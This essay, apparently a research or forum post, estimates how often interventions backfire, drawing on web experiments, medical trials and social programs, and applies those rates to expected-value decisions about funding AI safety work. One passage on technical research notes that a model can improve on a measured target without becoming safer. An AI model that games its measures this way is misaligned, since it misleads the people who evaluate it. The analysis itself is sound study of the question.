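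Later accounts usually don't report the harmful third separately. Kohavi and colleagues (2012), who ran Microsoft's experiments, give only the share that succeeded, and Kohavi (2014) combines the rest as "flat or negative". Kohavi also puts the failure rate at 80 to 90 percent for Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which engineers had already greatly improved. Bing is the better reference class for a new search feature, but the figure doesn't separate harmful ideas from useless ones. For Google, Kohavi and colleagues quote a book by Jim Manzi, which reports that about 10 percent of some 12,000 experiments in 2009 led to business changes. That figure counts only the results Google acted on, and Google may have ignored some improvements.

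Microsoft's rate of harm is about ten times the 3.4 percent that Welsh and Rocque found for crime prevention programs. The gap could reflect sample size rather than engineers having worse judgment than criminologists, because a website can test a change on millions of people. Suppose the true effects in two fields both average zero, with a spread of 0.05 SD. Statistically significant harm will appear in about 3 percent of studies with 100 people per group and about 43 percent of studies with 100,000 per group.

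The horizon is also short, typically a week or two, and a short-run measure can have the wrong sign. In one Bing experiment, a bug gave users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements.

### New treatments against established ones

Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*, looked for sets of trials that included every trial from the start, so that unpublished results would be counted. The four sets that qualified contained 743 publicly funded trials, mostly of cancer treatments, with 297,744 patients. Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones and slightly less than half did worse, and this balance had not changed in half a century.

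Djulbegovic and colleagues attribute this rate largely to the rule for starting a trial, rather than to experts' inability to predict the sign of an effect. Doctors may randomize patients only if they are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, so a new treatment that everyone expected to win would not get a trial. If investigators could predict the winner 80 percent of the time, most patients and doctors would refuse randomization. The rate therefore describes treatments whose effects were already in doubt. A funder who supported only disputed projects should likewise expect more harm than one who supported only projects that nearly everybody thought would help.

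Counting every small difference also makes the split more even. Dent and Raftery (2011), in *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, report how many results were significant in trials funded by a British health program and by the US National Cancer Institute. *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations* reports the same for noninferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment, often one that is cheaper or easier to take, is about as good as the old one.

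| Trials | Comparisons | New treatment significantly better | New treatment significantly worse | Worse, as a share of significant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Cancer Institute | 654 | 176 | 45 | 20% |
| British health program | 85 | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| Canadian public cancer group | 84 | 21 | 5 | 19% |
| GlaxoSmithKline, cancer | 50 | 21 | 1 | 5% |
| Noninferiority trials | 182 | 28 | 22 | 44% |

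In all three publicly funded sets, about one significant result in five went against the new treatment. The company's single harmful result may mean that it tested better drugs or chose weaker comparisons, but we can't tell which from the counts. Investigators in noninferiority trials don't need the new treatment to be better, so it isn't surprising that their significant results split almost evenly for and against it.

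### Overturned medical practices

Another group of researchers counted "medical reversals", in which a trial finds that an established practice is no better than an older or lesser one. These include useless practices as well as harmful ones, so not every reversal is a case of an intervention doing the opposite of what was intended. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) found 146 reversals in ten years of one leading journal. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez and colleagues, 2019) found 396.

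| Denominator | 2013 count | 2019 count |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of any practice | 146 of 1,344 (11%) | 396 of 3,017 (13%) |
| Studies of established practices | 146 of 363 (40%) | 396 of 1,644 (24%) |

The two counts give similar reversal rates if the denominator includes studies of new practices, but very different rates if it includes only studies of established ones. In the earlier count, 27 percent of the studies tested an established practice, compared with 54 percent in the later one. Herrera-Perez and colleagues may have enlarged their denominator by counting a practice as established if doctors used it regularly outside trials, even if it wasn't widespread. The counts also covered different journals and years, and the later one included only randomized trials. Herrera-Perez and colleagues removed 19 reversals that systematic reviews contradicted, but this lowered their rate by only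 about one percentage point.

The category of practices that are useless or worse combines those that backfire with those that merely don't work. Wearable activity trackers backfired, since people who used them lost significantly less weight than people who didn't. The drug bevacizumab merely failed to extend the lives of women with advanced breast cancer. Researchers are also more likely to test an established practice if they already doubt it, so even the 24 percent figure probably overstates how many established practices are useless or worse.

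### The rates side by side

The last column of the table gives the likely bias of each figure as an estimate of how often that kind of intervention does net harm.

| Class | What counts as an error | Horizon | Rate | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft product changes | Target measure significantly worse | Weeks | 33% | Small for the measure, unknown for users |
| New cancer treatments (US) | Significantly worse than standard | Months to years | 7% | Too low: misses small harms |
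| New treatments, publicly funded | Any amount worse than standard | Months to years | Just under 50% | Too high: tests disputed treatments |
| Established medical practices (2019 count) | No better than a lesser one | Months to years | 24% | Too high: includes useless practices |
| Crime prevention programs | Significantly more offending | Often 6 to 12 months | 3.4% | Too low: misses small harms |
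| Large education trials | Estimated true effect below zero | End of program | 21% | Unknown: 0 to 61% fits the data |
| Government nudges | Estimated true effect below zero | Short | 21% | Unknown: depends on the model |
| Development programs, new place | Less common sign for that program | Mixed | About 27% | Too high: includes chance errors |
| Children's programs | Adult effect below zero | To adulthood | 2.5% | Too low: researchers follow promising programs |
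| Six famous long follow-ups | Late estimate negative | 7 to 40 years | 50% | Too high: some are famous for surprises |
| Nine AI safety episodes | Net harm | Up to 25 years | 0 to 78% | Too high: chosen because people dispute them |

Much of the variation in rates comes from how errors are defined and how large the studies are. The two classes with a rate of 21 percent cover very different work, but both use an estimate of true effects. The classes with long horizons have the fewest cases or the strongest selection.

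### The case for the outside view

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, and that their forecasts are too optimistic because they rely on their own plans and neglect the statistics of the past. They called this the inside view. The outside view starts from the record of similar cases.

Daniel Kahneman's favorite example was a team he assembled to write a school textbook. The members expected to finish in about two years. One of them then recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years. In an extract published by McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls that accuracy "surely a fluke" but supports using the method because a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

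Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association recommended it in 2005, alongside traditional methods. The forecaster collects the cost overruns of comparable projects and raises the new budget until the chance of exceeding it is acceptably low. Collins mentions the Edinburgh tram in *The outside view*. In 2004, forecasters estimated it would cost about £400 million, with a one in five chance of going over. A shortened line opened ten years later at a cost of £776 million. One overrun doesn't refute a forecast that allowed for it, but it shows how far a new case can be from the middle of its reference class.

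The argument for using a reference class is strong when the question is whether an intervention will do the opposite of what was intended. Nearly every planner expects a benefit, so that expectation does little to distinguish good programs from harmful ones. A rate from past cases at least gives harm some probability.

### The case against using it loosely

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, had praised the outside view but later concluded that the term had become too vague. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he reports asking people what they meant when they said that something seemed unlikely "on the outside view". Some had a reference class with a data set, while others only felt that the prediction was weird. He also objects to combining outside-view and inside-view methods with weights chosen by intuition, which he says is neither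 Tetlock's advice nor the lesson of the forecasting tournaments.

Yudkowsky's test for a reference class is whether the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. If it does, the argument is an analogy. Someone who predicts when they'll finish their Christmas shopping from when they finished in previous years passes this test, but someone who picks five historical events with the same outcome and adds a sixth that only vaguely resembles them does not. The difference is one of degree, since even the shopper assumes this year will be like earlier ones, but the degree matters. A prison visit for teenagers and a reading program have more in common with each other than either has with a new way of training language models, so most classes in the table are analogies when applied to AI safety.

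A useful reference class should match the new case in how quickly and clearly people learn that they were wrong, because quick feedback lets them stop before a harm grows. It should also have a similar time horizon, and its members should have been selected in a similar way, since ideas that have survived years of criticism will fail less often than first attempts. Enough of its cases must have settled outcomes to estimate a rate.

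### Technical research, regulation and advocacy

Forecasters often divide a hard question into parts that have reference classes, and this works fairly well for technical safety research. One part is whether a new training method reduces some measured kind of bad behavior. Website experiments are a reasonable class for this because in both cases developers choose a measure, compare the changed system with the unchanged one, get an answer quickly and discard most of what fails. Microsoft's rate of one third is then a plausible starting estimate of how often an untested idea backfires, and the rate should be much lower for a method that has already passed a careful test. But a model can improve on the measure without becoming safer, just as Bing's revenue rose when its results got worse.

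The other part of the question is whether the research speeds up dangerous systems more than it helps people control them. The dispute over RLHF was about this. No class in the table covers it, so a researcher would need a list of safety work in older fields, such as nuclear power or virology, with a judgment of whether each project also spread the danger. Nobody appears to have compiled one, so the website rate covers only the first part.

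For regulation, the closest classes are large social programs and government nudges. Officials choose and run them under political pressure, and many have settled results. The 21 percent estimate is a weak fit for a narrow rule, such as a duty to report security incidents, and a worse one for a sweeping law. Evaluators could keep some people out of the social programs, but a law that limits the training of AI models applies to every company in the country, leaving no untreated group. Its main harms might also come from how companies respond, for example by moving their work abroad. Past laws on medicines, aircraft or chemicals would match more closely in horizon and selection, but researchers would have to establish what each industry would have done without the law, and many cases would stay unresolved.

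Public advocacy is the hardest intervention to match with a reference class. Nudge trials can help predict whether a letter will persuade people to write to their representatives, which advocates learn within weeks. But critics of AI advocacy fear that a warning will attract people who want to build the dangerous thing, as Yudkowsky's warnings may have done. Among programs that warn teenagers about crime and drugs, Scared Straight made things worse and DARE probably had no effect. Two programs are too few to give a rate, and company founders respond to different incentives than teenagers do. No one has measured how often advocacy does net harm, so a forecaster who gives a rate is estimating it from an argument about how the harm would happen.

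### Averages and ranges

When several classes fit moderately well, a forecaster can average their rates, but only after converting them to the same definition of error. Averaging the 3.4 percent for crime programs with the 24 percent for medical practices would be meaningless, because the first figure counts significant harms and the second includes practices that have no effect.

Suppose three classes, measured the same way, have rates of 30, 20 and 5 percent. A forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the new case behaves like the first, a 30 percent chance that it behaves like the second and a 20 percent chance that it behaves like the third. The combined rate is 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 22 percent. Swapping the weights on the first and third classes gives 14.5 percent. If the weights come only from intuition, Kokotajlo's objection applies, and the forecaster should report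 both results.

A different method suits a narrow class inside a broad one. If k of the n narrow cases did harm and the broad class has a rate of r, a common estimate is

rate = (k + m × r) / (n + m),

where m is the number of narrow cases that the broad rate is worth as evidence. Suppose one of five similar projects did harm and the broad rate is 5 percent. If m is 20, the estimate is (1 + 1) / 25 = 8 percent. If the narrow classes within the broad one differ greatly from each other, the broad rate deserves less trust. With an m of 2, the estimate is about 16 percent. As the number of narrow cases grows, the choice of m matters less.

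A weighted average of the possible rates is enough for a single project if the forecaster can defend the weights. Someone planning many projects that depend on the same unknown would learn more from the possible rates themselves, because the average can mislead. Suppose a foundation funds 20 projects, and their true rate of harm is either 5 percent or 45 percent, with equal probability. The average is 25 percent, so the expected number of harmful projects is five. But about one project will do harm if the rate is 5 percent, and about nine will if it is 45 percent. The chance of exactly five is only about 2 percent, compared with 20 percent if the true rate were 25 percent.

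## Using a sign-error rate in expected-value estimates of AI safety work

A sign-error rate of 30 percent can be a good reason for a funder to reject one project and no obstacle to funding another. A project's expected value also depends on how much good it would do if it helps and how much damage it would do if it backfires.

### The break-even rate

Call the chance of harm p, the benefit if the project helps b, and the harm if it backfires h. The expected value of the project is

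(1 − p)b − ph.

A project's expected value is zero when its chance of doing harm, p, equals the break-even rate b / (b + h), where b is the benefit if it works and h is the harm if it backfires. The expected value is negative when p is higher. Suppose a project has a 40 percent chance of doing harm and would otherwise bring 100 units of benefit. If the harm would also be 100 units, the expected value is 60 − 40 = 20. If the harm would be 200 units, it is 60 − 80 = −20.

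| Size of the harm compared with the benefit | Break-even rate |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 67% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice as large | 33% |
| Ten times as large | 9% |

Most of the rates a funder could borrow from other fields lie between 3 and 50 percent. If harm and benefit are equally large, a project breaks even at a rate of 50 percent and has a positive expected value at any lower rate. If the harm would be ten times as large as the benefit, the break-even rate is about 9 percent, and a rate of 21 percent is more than twice that. People can therefore agree on the rate and still disagree about the project. In the dispute over RLHF, for example, the two sides argued mostly about the size of the speed-up, not about how often such research backfires.

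The formula assumes that every project either helps or does harm. If 40 percent do harm and 30 percent do nothing, only 30 percent help. When a helpful project gains 100 units and a harmful one loses 100, the expected value is 30 − 40 = −10, instead of the 20 that the formula gives. A funder who uses a sign-error rate therefore also needs to estimate the share of projects that do nothing.

### Two ways to misuse the rate

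One mistake is to subtract harms that the estimate already includes. Suppose an analyst gives the project above an expected value of 20 units, having allowed for a 40 percent chance of losing 100. A critic who has read that 40 percent of similar projects backfire subtracts 40 units and gets −20, counting the same harm twice. The subtraction is right only if the analyst's figure left out the harm. Many estimates include some harms and leave out others. It helps to ask the analyst for her own estimate of the chance of harm. If she says 10 percent and the rate in the reference class is 30 percent, she and the critic can argue about the difference.

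Another mistake is to leave the rate unchanged after learning more about a particular project. Suppose 30 percent of projects of a given type do harm, and the funder asks outside reviewers to look for ways this one could backfire. Reviewers find a serious problem in 60 percent of harmful projects and mistakenly report one in 20 percent of good projects. If they report no serious problem, the chance of harm falls from 30 to 18 percent. If they report one, it rises to 56 percent. With a benefit of 100 and a harm of 200, the break-even rate is 33 percent, so the funder should go ahead only if the reviewers report no serious problem.

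### Combining a starting belief with an estimate

Projects vary in how much good they do, so a fuller calculation replaces the two fixed sizes with a range. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky argued that donors make a mistake when they rank charities by taking rough expected-value calculations at face value. His example is a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars, which should rank below one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. He asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to work out the mathematics for charities.

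The method is the one Bernard later used for long-range forecasts, except that the starting average need not be zero. If the starting belief and the estimate both follow bell curves, the new best guess is an average of the two, each weighted by one divided by its variance. Suppose projects of this kind have an average value of 0.2 and a spread of 1, so that about 42 percent of them do harm. Someone estimates that this project is worth 2, with a standard error of 3. The weights are 1 and 1/9, and the new best guess is

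(0.2 × 1 + 2 × 1/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 0.38.

The remaining spread is 0.95, and the chance that the project does harm is 34 percent. Someone who took the estimate literally would have expected five times as much value and put the chance of harm at 25 percent.

| Estimate | Standard error | New best guess | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.64 | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.10 | 6% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.38 | 34% |
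| 2 | 10 | 0.22 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 3% |

The 0.38 already accounts for the 34 percent chance of harm. In this example, helpful projects do 0.91 of good on average and harmful ones do 0.63 of harm, which gives 0.66 × 0.91 − 0.34 × 0.63 ≈ 0.38. Subtracting more for backfire would be the double counting described above.

A sign-error rate fixes only the ratio of the average to the spread in the starting belief. A rate of 42 percent also fits projects with an average of 2 and a spread of 10. With that starting belief, the same estimate gives a best guess of 2 and a 24 percent chance of harm. A funder therefore has to judge how much projects differ in value as well as how often they backfire.

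Some donors adjust rough estimates by multiplying them by 10 or 20 percent. Karnofsky objected that these percentages don't depend on how weak the estimate is or how far it is from what experience suggests. This adjustment also can't turn an estimated benefit into a harm, since 10 percent of a positive number is still positive.

Under Karnofsky's method, a very large claim can count for less the larger it is. Suppose the starting average is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody claims a benefit of X with a standard error that is also X. The new best guess is X / (X² + 1), which is about 0.1 when X is 10 and 0.001 when X is 1,000. Karnofsky was arguing partly against the idea that work to prevent human extinction must be the best use of money because any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

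The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments with adjusting estimates in this way, but said that a bell curve is the wrong shape for extreme cases. He also pointed out that the log-normal curve, which many people use for the value of charities, allows only positive values, although some interventions do net harm. Starting from that curve therefore assumes a sign-error rate of zero.

### The optimizer's curse

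Funders usually compare many proposals and choose the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option will on average fall short of its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased, because picking the highest estimate favors those that are too high by chance.

If three options are equally good, the one with the highest estimate will fall short of that estimate by 0.85 standard errors on average. With 30 equally good options, the average shortfall is about 2 standard errors, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The problem shrinks when the options' true values differ, though less than the paper originally claimed. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected a simulation error in it. If the true values of three options are one standard error apart, the average shortfall is 0.54 standard errors, not 0.22, and the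 decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time.

The curse also makes funders underestimate the chance of harm. Suppose a funder receives 20 proposals from the class whose true values have an average of 0.2 and a spread of 1, and estimates each value with a standard error of 3. The highest estimate will be about 6.1 on average. Taken literally, that estimate implies a 2 percent chance of harm. But the project's true value will average only 0.8, and it will do harm about 21 percent of the time.

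Choosing the top proposal is still sensible here, because a proposal picked at random would do harm 42 percent of the time. Andrew Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026) makes the general point that people are over-optimistic about the value of what they choose, but the choice itself need not be bad. The choice can be bad when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which essentially shows that people can then predictably choose the wrong option. In the table above, the project with an estimate of 1 and a standard error of 0.5 is worth more than twice as much as the one with an estimate of 2 and a standard error of 3, and is far less likely to do harm.

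Companies that test changes on their users face the same problem. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the experiments companies select for launch often have inflated effect estimates, and correct for this by lowering the estimates.

GiveWell's early charity recommendations show how estimates can fall without changing sign. The forum essay *Steelmanning the Case Against Unquantifiable Interventions* reports that GiveWell looked at about 400 charities in its early years and recommended 10, only one of which it still recommended when the essay appeared. GiveWell dropped most of the others because it lowered its estimates, and none seems to have turned out harmful or nearly useless. This is what the curse predicts for a list chosen on good evidence. It is less reassuring about AI safety projects, whose estimates are much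 rougher.

### One project worked through

Suppose a foundation is considering a grant for research on a new way of training models to admit their mistakes. For illustration, its analyst assumes that similar projects have an average value of 5 units and a spread of 10. About 31 percent of such projects would then do harm, close to the one third of product changes that backfired at Microsoft.

The analyst thinks the research would produce 30 units of safety benefit, but that companies would also use the method to make better products, which would bring dangerous systems forward by 5 days. If each day does 2 units of harm, the total harm is 10 units and the net estimate is 20. She puts the standard error at 24 units for the benefit and 18 for the harm. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(24² + 18²) = 30 units. The estimate then gets a tenth of the weight and her earlier best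 guess of 5 units gets the rest, so her new best guess is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5 units, with a 25 percent chance of net harm.

The answer depends mostly on the starting belief, which is also the hardest part to defend because website experiments don't cover the risk of speeding up AI. The table keeps the estimate at 20 and changes only the reference class.

| Starting rate of harm | Starting average | New best guess | Chance of harm |
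|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 8 | 9.2 | 17% |
| 31% | 5 | 6.5 | 25% |
| 50% | 0 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 62% | −3 | −0.7 | 53% |

Changing the cost of a day has a fairly small effect on the best guess. If it were 7 units instead of 2, the net estimate would be −5, but with the same standard error the best guess would fall only from 6.5 to 4. Better evidence would help more, and Karnofsky recommends looking for several lines of analysis that are as unrelated as possible. If four independent analysts each arrived at 20 with a standard error of 30, the best guess would rise to 9.6 and the chance of harm would fall to 12 percent. Four analysts who all relied on the same guess about the cost of a day would improve the estimate much less.

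As with long-range forecasts, the bell curve probably makes the project look safer than it is. A 1 percent chance of contributing to a disaster that destroys 1,000 units of value would subtract 10 units from the project's expected value and make it negative.

### Acting on a small positive value

Some people would support the grant in this example if there were no better use for the money. They think a rational person settles on a probability, however rough, and then chooses the option with the highest expected value. Greaves calls this the sceptical response to cluelessness and thinks it may be correct. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, notes that the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen later called it naive.

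The best argument for this position is that the funder can't avoid choosing. If supporting the project has a 25 percent chance of being worse than not supporting it, then not supporting it has a 75 percent chance of being worse. Some rejected researchers will find other money, and others may take jobs building more capable models. Saving the money for later is also risky. One commenter on the forum summary *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* suggests that piling up resources indefinitely probably makes their owner a target for powerful groups.

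Critics answer that 6.5 units isn't really the funder's estimate if a different, equally reasonable reference class would have made it −0.7. Defenders can reply that the decision still depends on the number even if the funder refuses to name one. They are right that the funder has to choose, but this doesn't show that the available evidence favors either option.

### When no single rate is justified

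Suppose a funder has looked at every class and can say only that the chance of harm lies between 15 and 55 percent, with no evidence favoring one figure in that range over another. If the work would do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, its expected value lies between +70 and −10. Some philosophers represent beliefs like the funder's with a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and call these imprecise probabilities.

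The funder then needs a new rule for choosing. Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that we can't rule out the maximality rule, under which an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. In the example, this rule permits both supporting the project and leaving it alone. If the range were 10 to 40 percent, the project's expected value would run from +80 to +20, and the funder would have to prefer the project to doing nothing, even though the probability is still imprecise.

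Mogensen compares distributing bednets, an example he takes from Greaves, with a charity that grants the wishes of sick children. Besides changing the size of the population, saving lives may shift the risk of human extinction, and even a tiny shift could outweigh everything else. Since nobody knows whether the risk would rise or fall, he concludes that a purely impartial donor needn't prefer the bednets. He argues that work aimed directly at extinction, such as raising awareness of the dangers of AI, doesn't easily avoid this problem, because good evidence that it works is lacking. DiGiovanni draws a similar conclusion about nearly any two actions, and the forum essay *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness* criticizes Mogensen for still being inclined to believe the usual rankings of causes.

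The ends of the range are as hard to defend as a single number. If the funder had said 20 to 45 percent instead of 15 to 55, the value would have run from +60 to +10 and the project would have been required. Mogensen concedes that he can't prove that a rational person's range must be wide enough for his conclusion, and that there is no accepted theory of how evidence determines the range. He relies on an intuition that he thinks most people share. He also mentions that the range could have blurred edges, but someone would still have to judge how blurred they should be.

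The maximality rule also has a problem with choices made one after another. Mogensen discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga about two bets, which also applies to grants. Suppose one project places safety researchers inside the leading AI company and another helps regulators inspect that company.

| | Company is careful | Company is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers inside the company | +15 | −10 |
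| Help for regulators | −10 | +15 |
| Both | +5 | +5 |

If the chance that the company is careful could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent, each project alone could have a negative expected value, so the funder is permitted to turn down the first and later the second. If she turns down both, she gives up a guaranteed gain of 5 units, even though each choice was permissible. Anyone who calls her irrational must reject the principle that a series of choices is rational if each choice is.

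Other rules have worse consequences. A funder could choose the option whose lowest possible expected value is highest, but if doing nothing counts as zero, she would have to reject any project with a possible loss. Mogensen thinks such pessimism may be rationally permissible but isn't required, and in some cases the rule would make the funder pay to avoid free information. Greaves considers a stricter rule, under which an option is permissible only if no other option beats it on any probability in the set. If different probabilities favor different options, no option is permissible under that rule, including inaction.

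Greaves isn't satisfied with the permissive rule either, because it treats the funder's choice like one between two equally good options. People who know that two options are equally good pick one without trouble, but people deciding about the far future feel deeply uneasy, and the rule doesn't explain why.

Some philosophers and commenters think imprecise probabilities are unnecessary. The commenter on the summary of Mogensen's paper holds that probabilities should always be precise, and that the same reasoning would apply to choices in one's own interest. That comparison is only partly fair, since people learn from their own lives within years. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, describes the problem without imprecise probabilities and still concludes that the standard theory can't handle it. Lewis's title suggests a more practical problem, that the probabilities are fragile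 and more evidence could easily change them. On that reading, the funder should spend more on gathering evidence before committing.

### Simple rules

Mogensen and the philosopher David Thorstad argue that people who can't work out long-run effects may reasonably rely on simple rules that ignore much of the information about those effects. A funder might support only projects that look good on several unrelated grounds, or avoid anything that could do irreversible damage. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* describes a related approach called cluster thinking, in which people are more hesitant to act on shakier reasoning.

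Simple rules are quick to apply, and they protect a funder against long arguments with one bad step. However, a rule becomes trustworthy by working in similar cases, and AI safety has almost no settled cases. The advice to hesitate also treats inaction as the safe choice, but when the reasoning for a project is shaky, the reasoning for leaving it alone may be just as shaky. A fairer rule would require equally strong reasons on both sides, and would allow hesitation only where waiting does little harm or is likely to bring better evidence.

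### What the rate changes in practice

A sign-error rate is perhaps most useful for deciding how to run a project, and these decisions are less sensitive to the exact figure.

In the earlier example of an outside review, the benefit is 100, the harm is 200 and the starting rate is 30 percent, so the project is worth 10 units without the review. A funder who commissions the review and goes ahead only if the reviewers find nothing can expect 32 units, so the review is worth up to 22. With a starting rate of 5 percent it would be worth nothing, because the funder would go ahead whatever the reviewers found. The review is useful for any starting rate between about 14 and 50 percent, and even a rough base rate is often enough to tell whether a project falls in that range.

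A pilot works in the same way if it can reveal the harm that people fear. A small trial of a training method will show whether models behave better, but not whether the method will speed up AI development. *Steelmanning the Case Against Unquantifiable Interventions* makes a related point about reforms such as fighting corruption: people who can't see the effect of an intervention can't use it to make the intervention better. (The essay sets work on extinction aside as even harder.)

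Harm also matters less if the funder can stop it. Suppose a project has a 40 percent chance of doing harm, with a benefit of 100 and a harm of 200, so its expected value is −20. If the funder could always stop a harmful project after a quarter of the damage, the harm would be 50 and the expected value would be +40. This requires an early enough warning sign. In the table, an alarm makes the funder stop the project, which removes three quarters of its effect, good or bad.

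| Harmful projects caught | Good projects stopped by mistake | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | −20 |
| 20% | None | −8 |
| 50% | None | +10 |
| 50% | 20% | +1 |
| All | None | +40 |

An early warning measure that catches half of the harmful projects is enough to make this one worth doing, but false alarms can cancel nearly all of the gain. For a new training method, the funder could watch whether companies adopt it in products without the accompanying safety checks, and she could pay the grant in yearly installments. Neither step helps once the researchers have published the method, because publication can't be undone. Founding a company is about as hard to undo. Projects that are this hard to reverse need a lower sign-error rate to be worth starting.

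Spreading money over several projects lowers the chance that the whole program does harm, but only if the projects fail for different reasons. Suppose each project has a 40 percent chance of losing its stake and a 60 percent chance of gaining the same amount. A funder who puts everything into one project has a 40 percent chance of doing net harm. If she divides it equally among ten projects whose errors are independent, the chance falls to 17 percent, with a further 20 percent chance of breaking even. The expected value is the same in both cases.

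Now suppose the ten projects share one unknown. There is an even chance that speeding up AI is very harmful. If it is, each project has a 70 percent chance of doing harm, and if it isn't, a 10 percent chance. Each project still has a 40 percent chance of doing harm overall, but the chance that all ten together do net harm is about 42 percent, so spreading the money does not reduce the risk of harm. A funder in this position should look for projects that do well when the others do badly, such as the pair involving the AI company and its regulators. Either of those projects could do harm on its own, but together they gain 5 units whichever way the unknown turns out.
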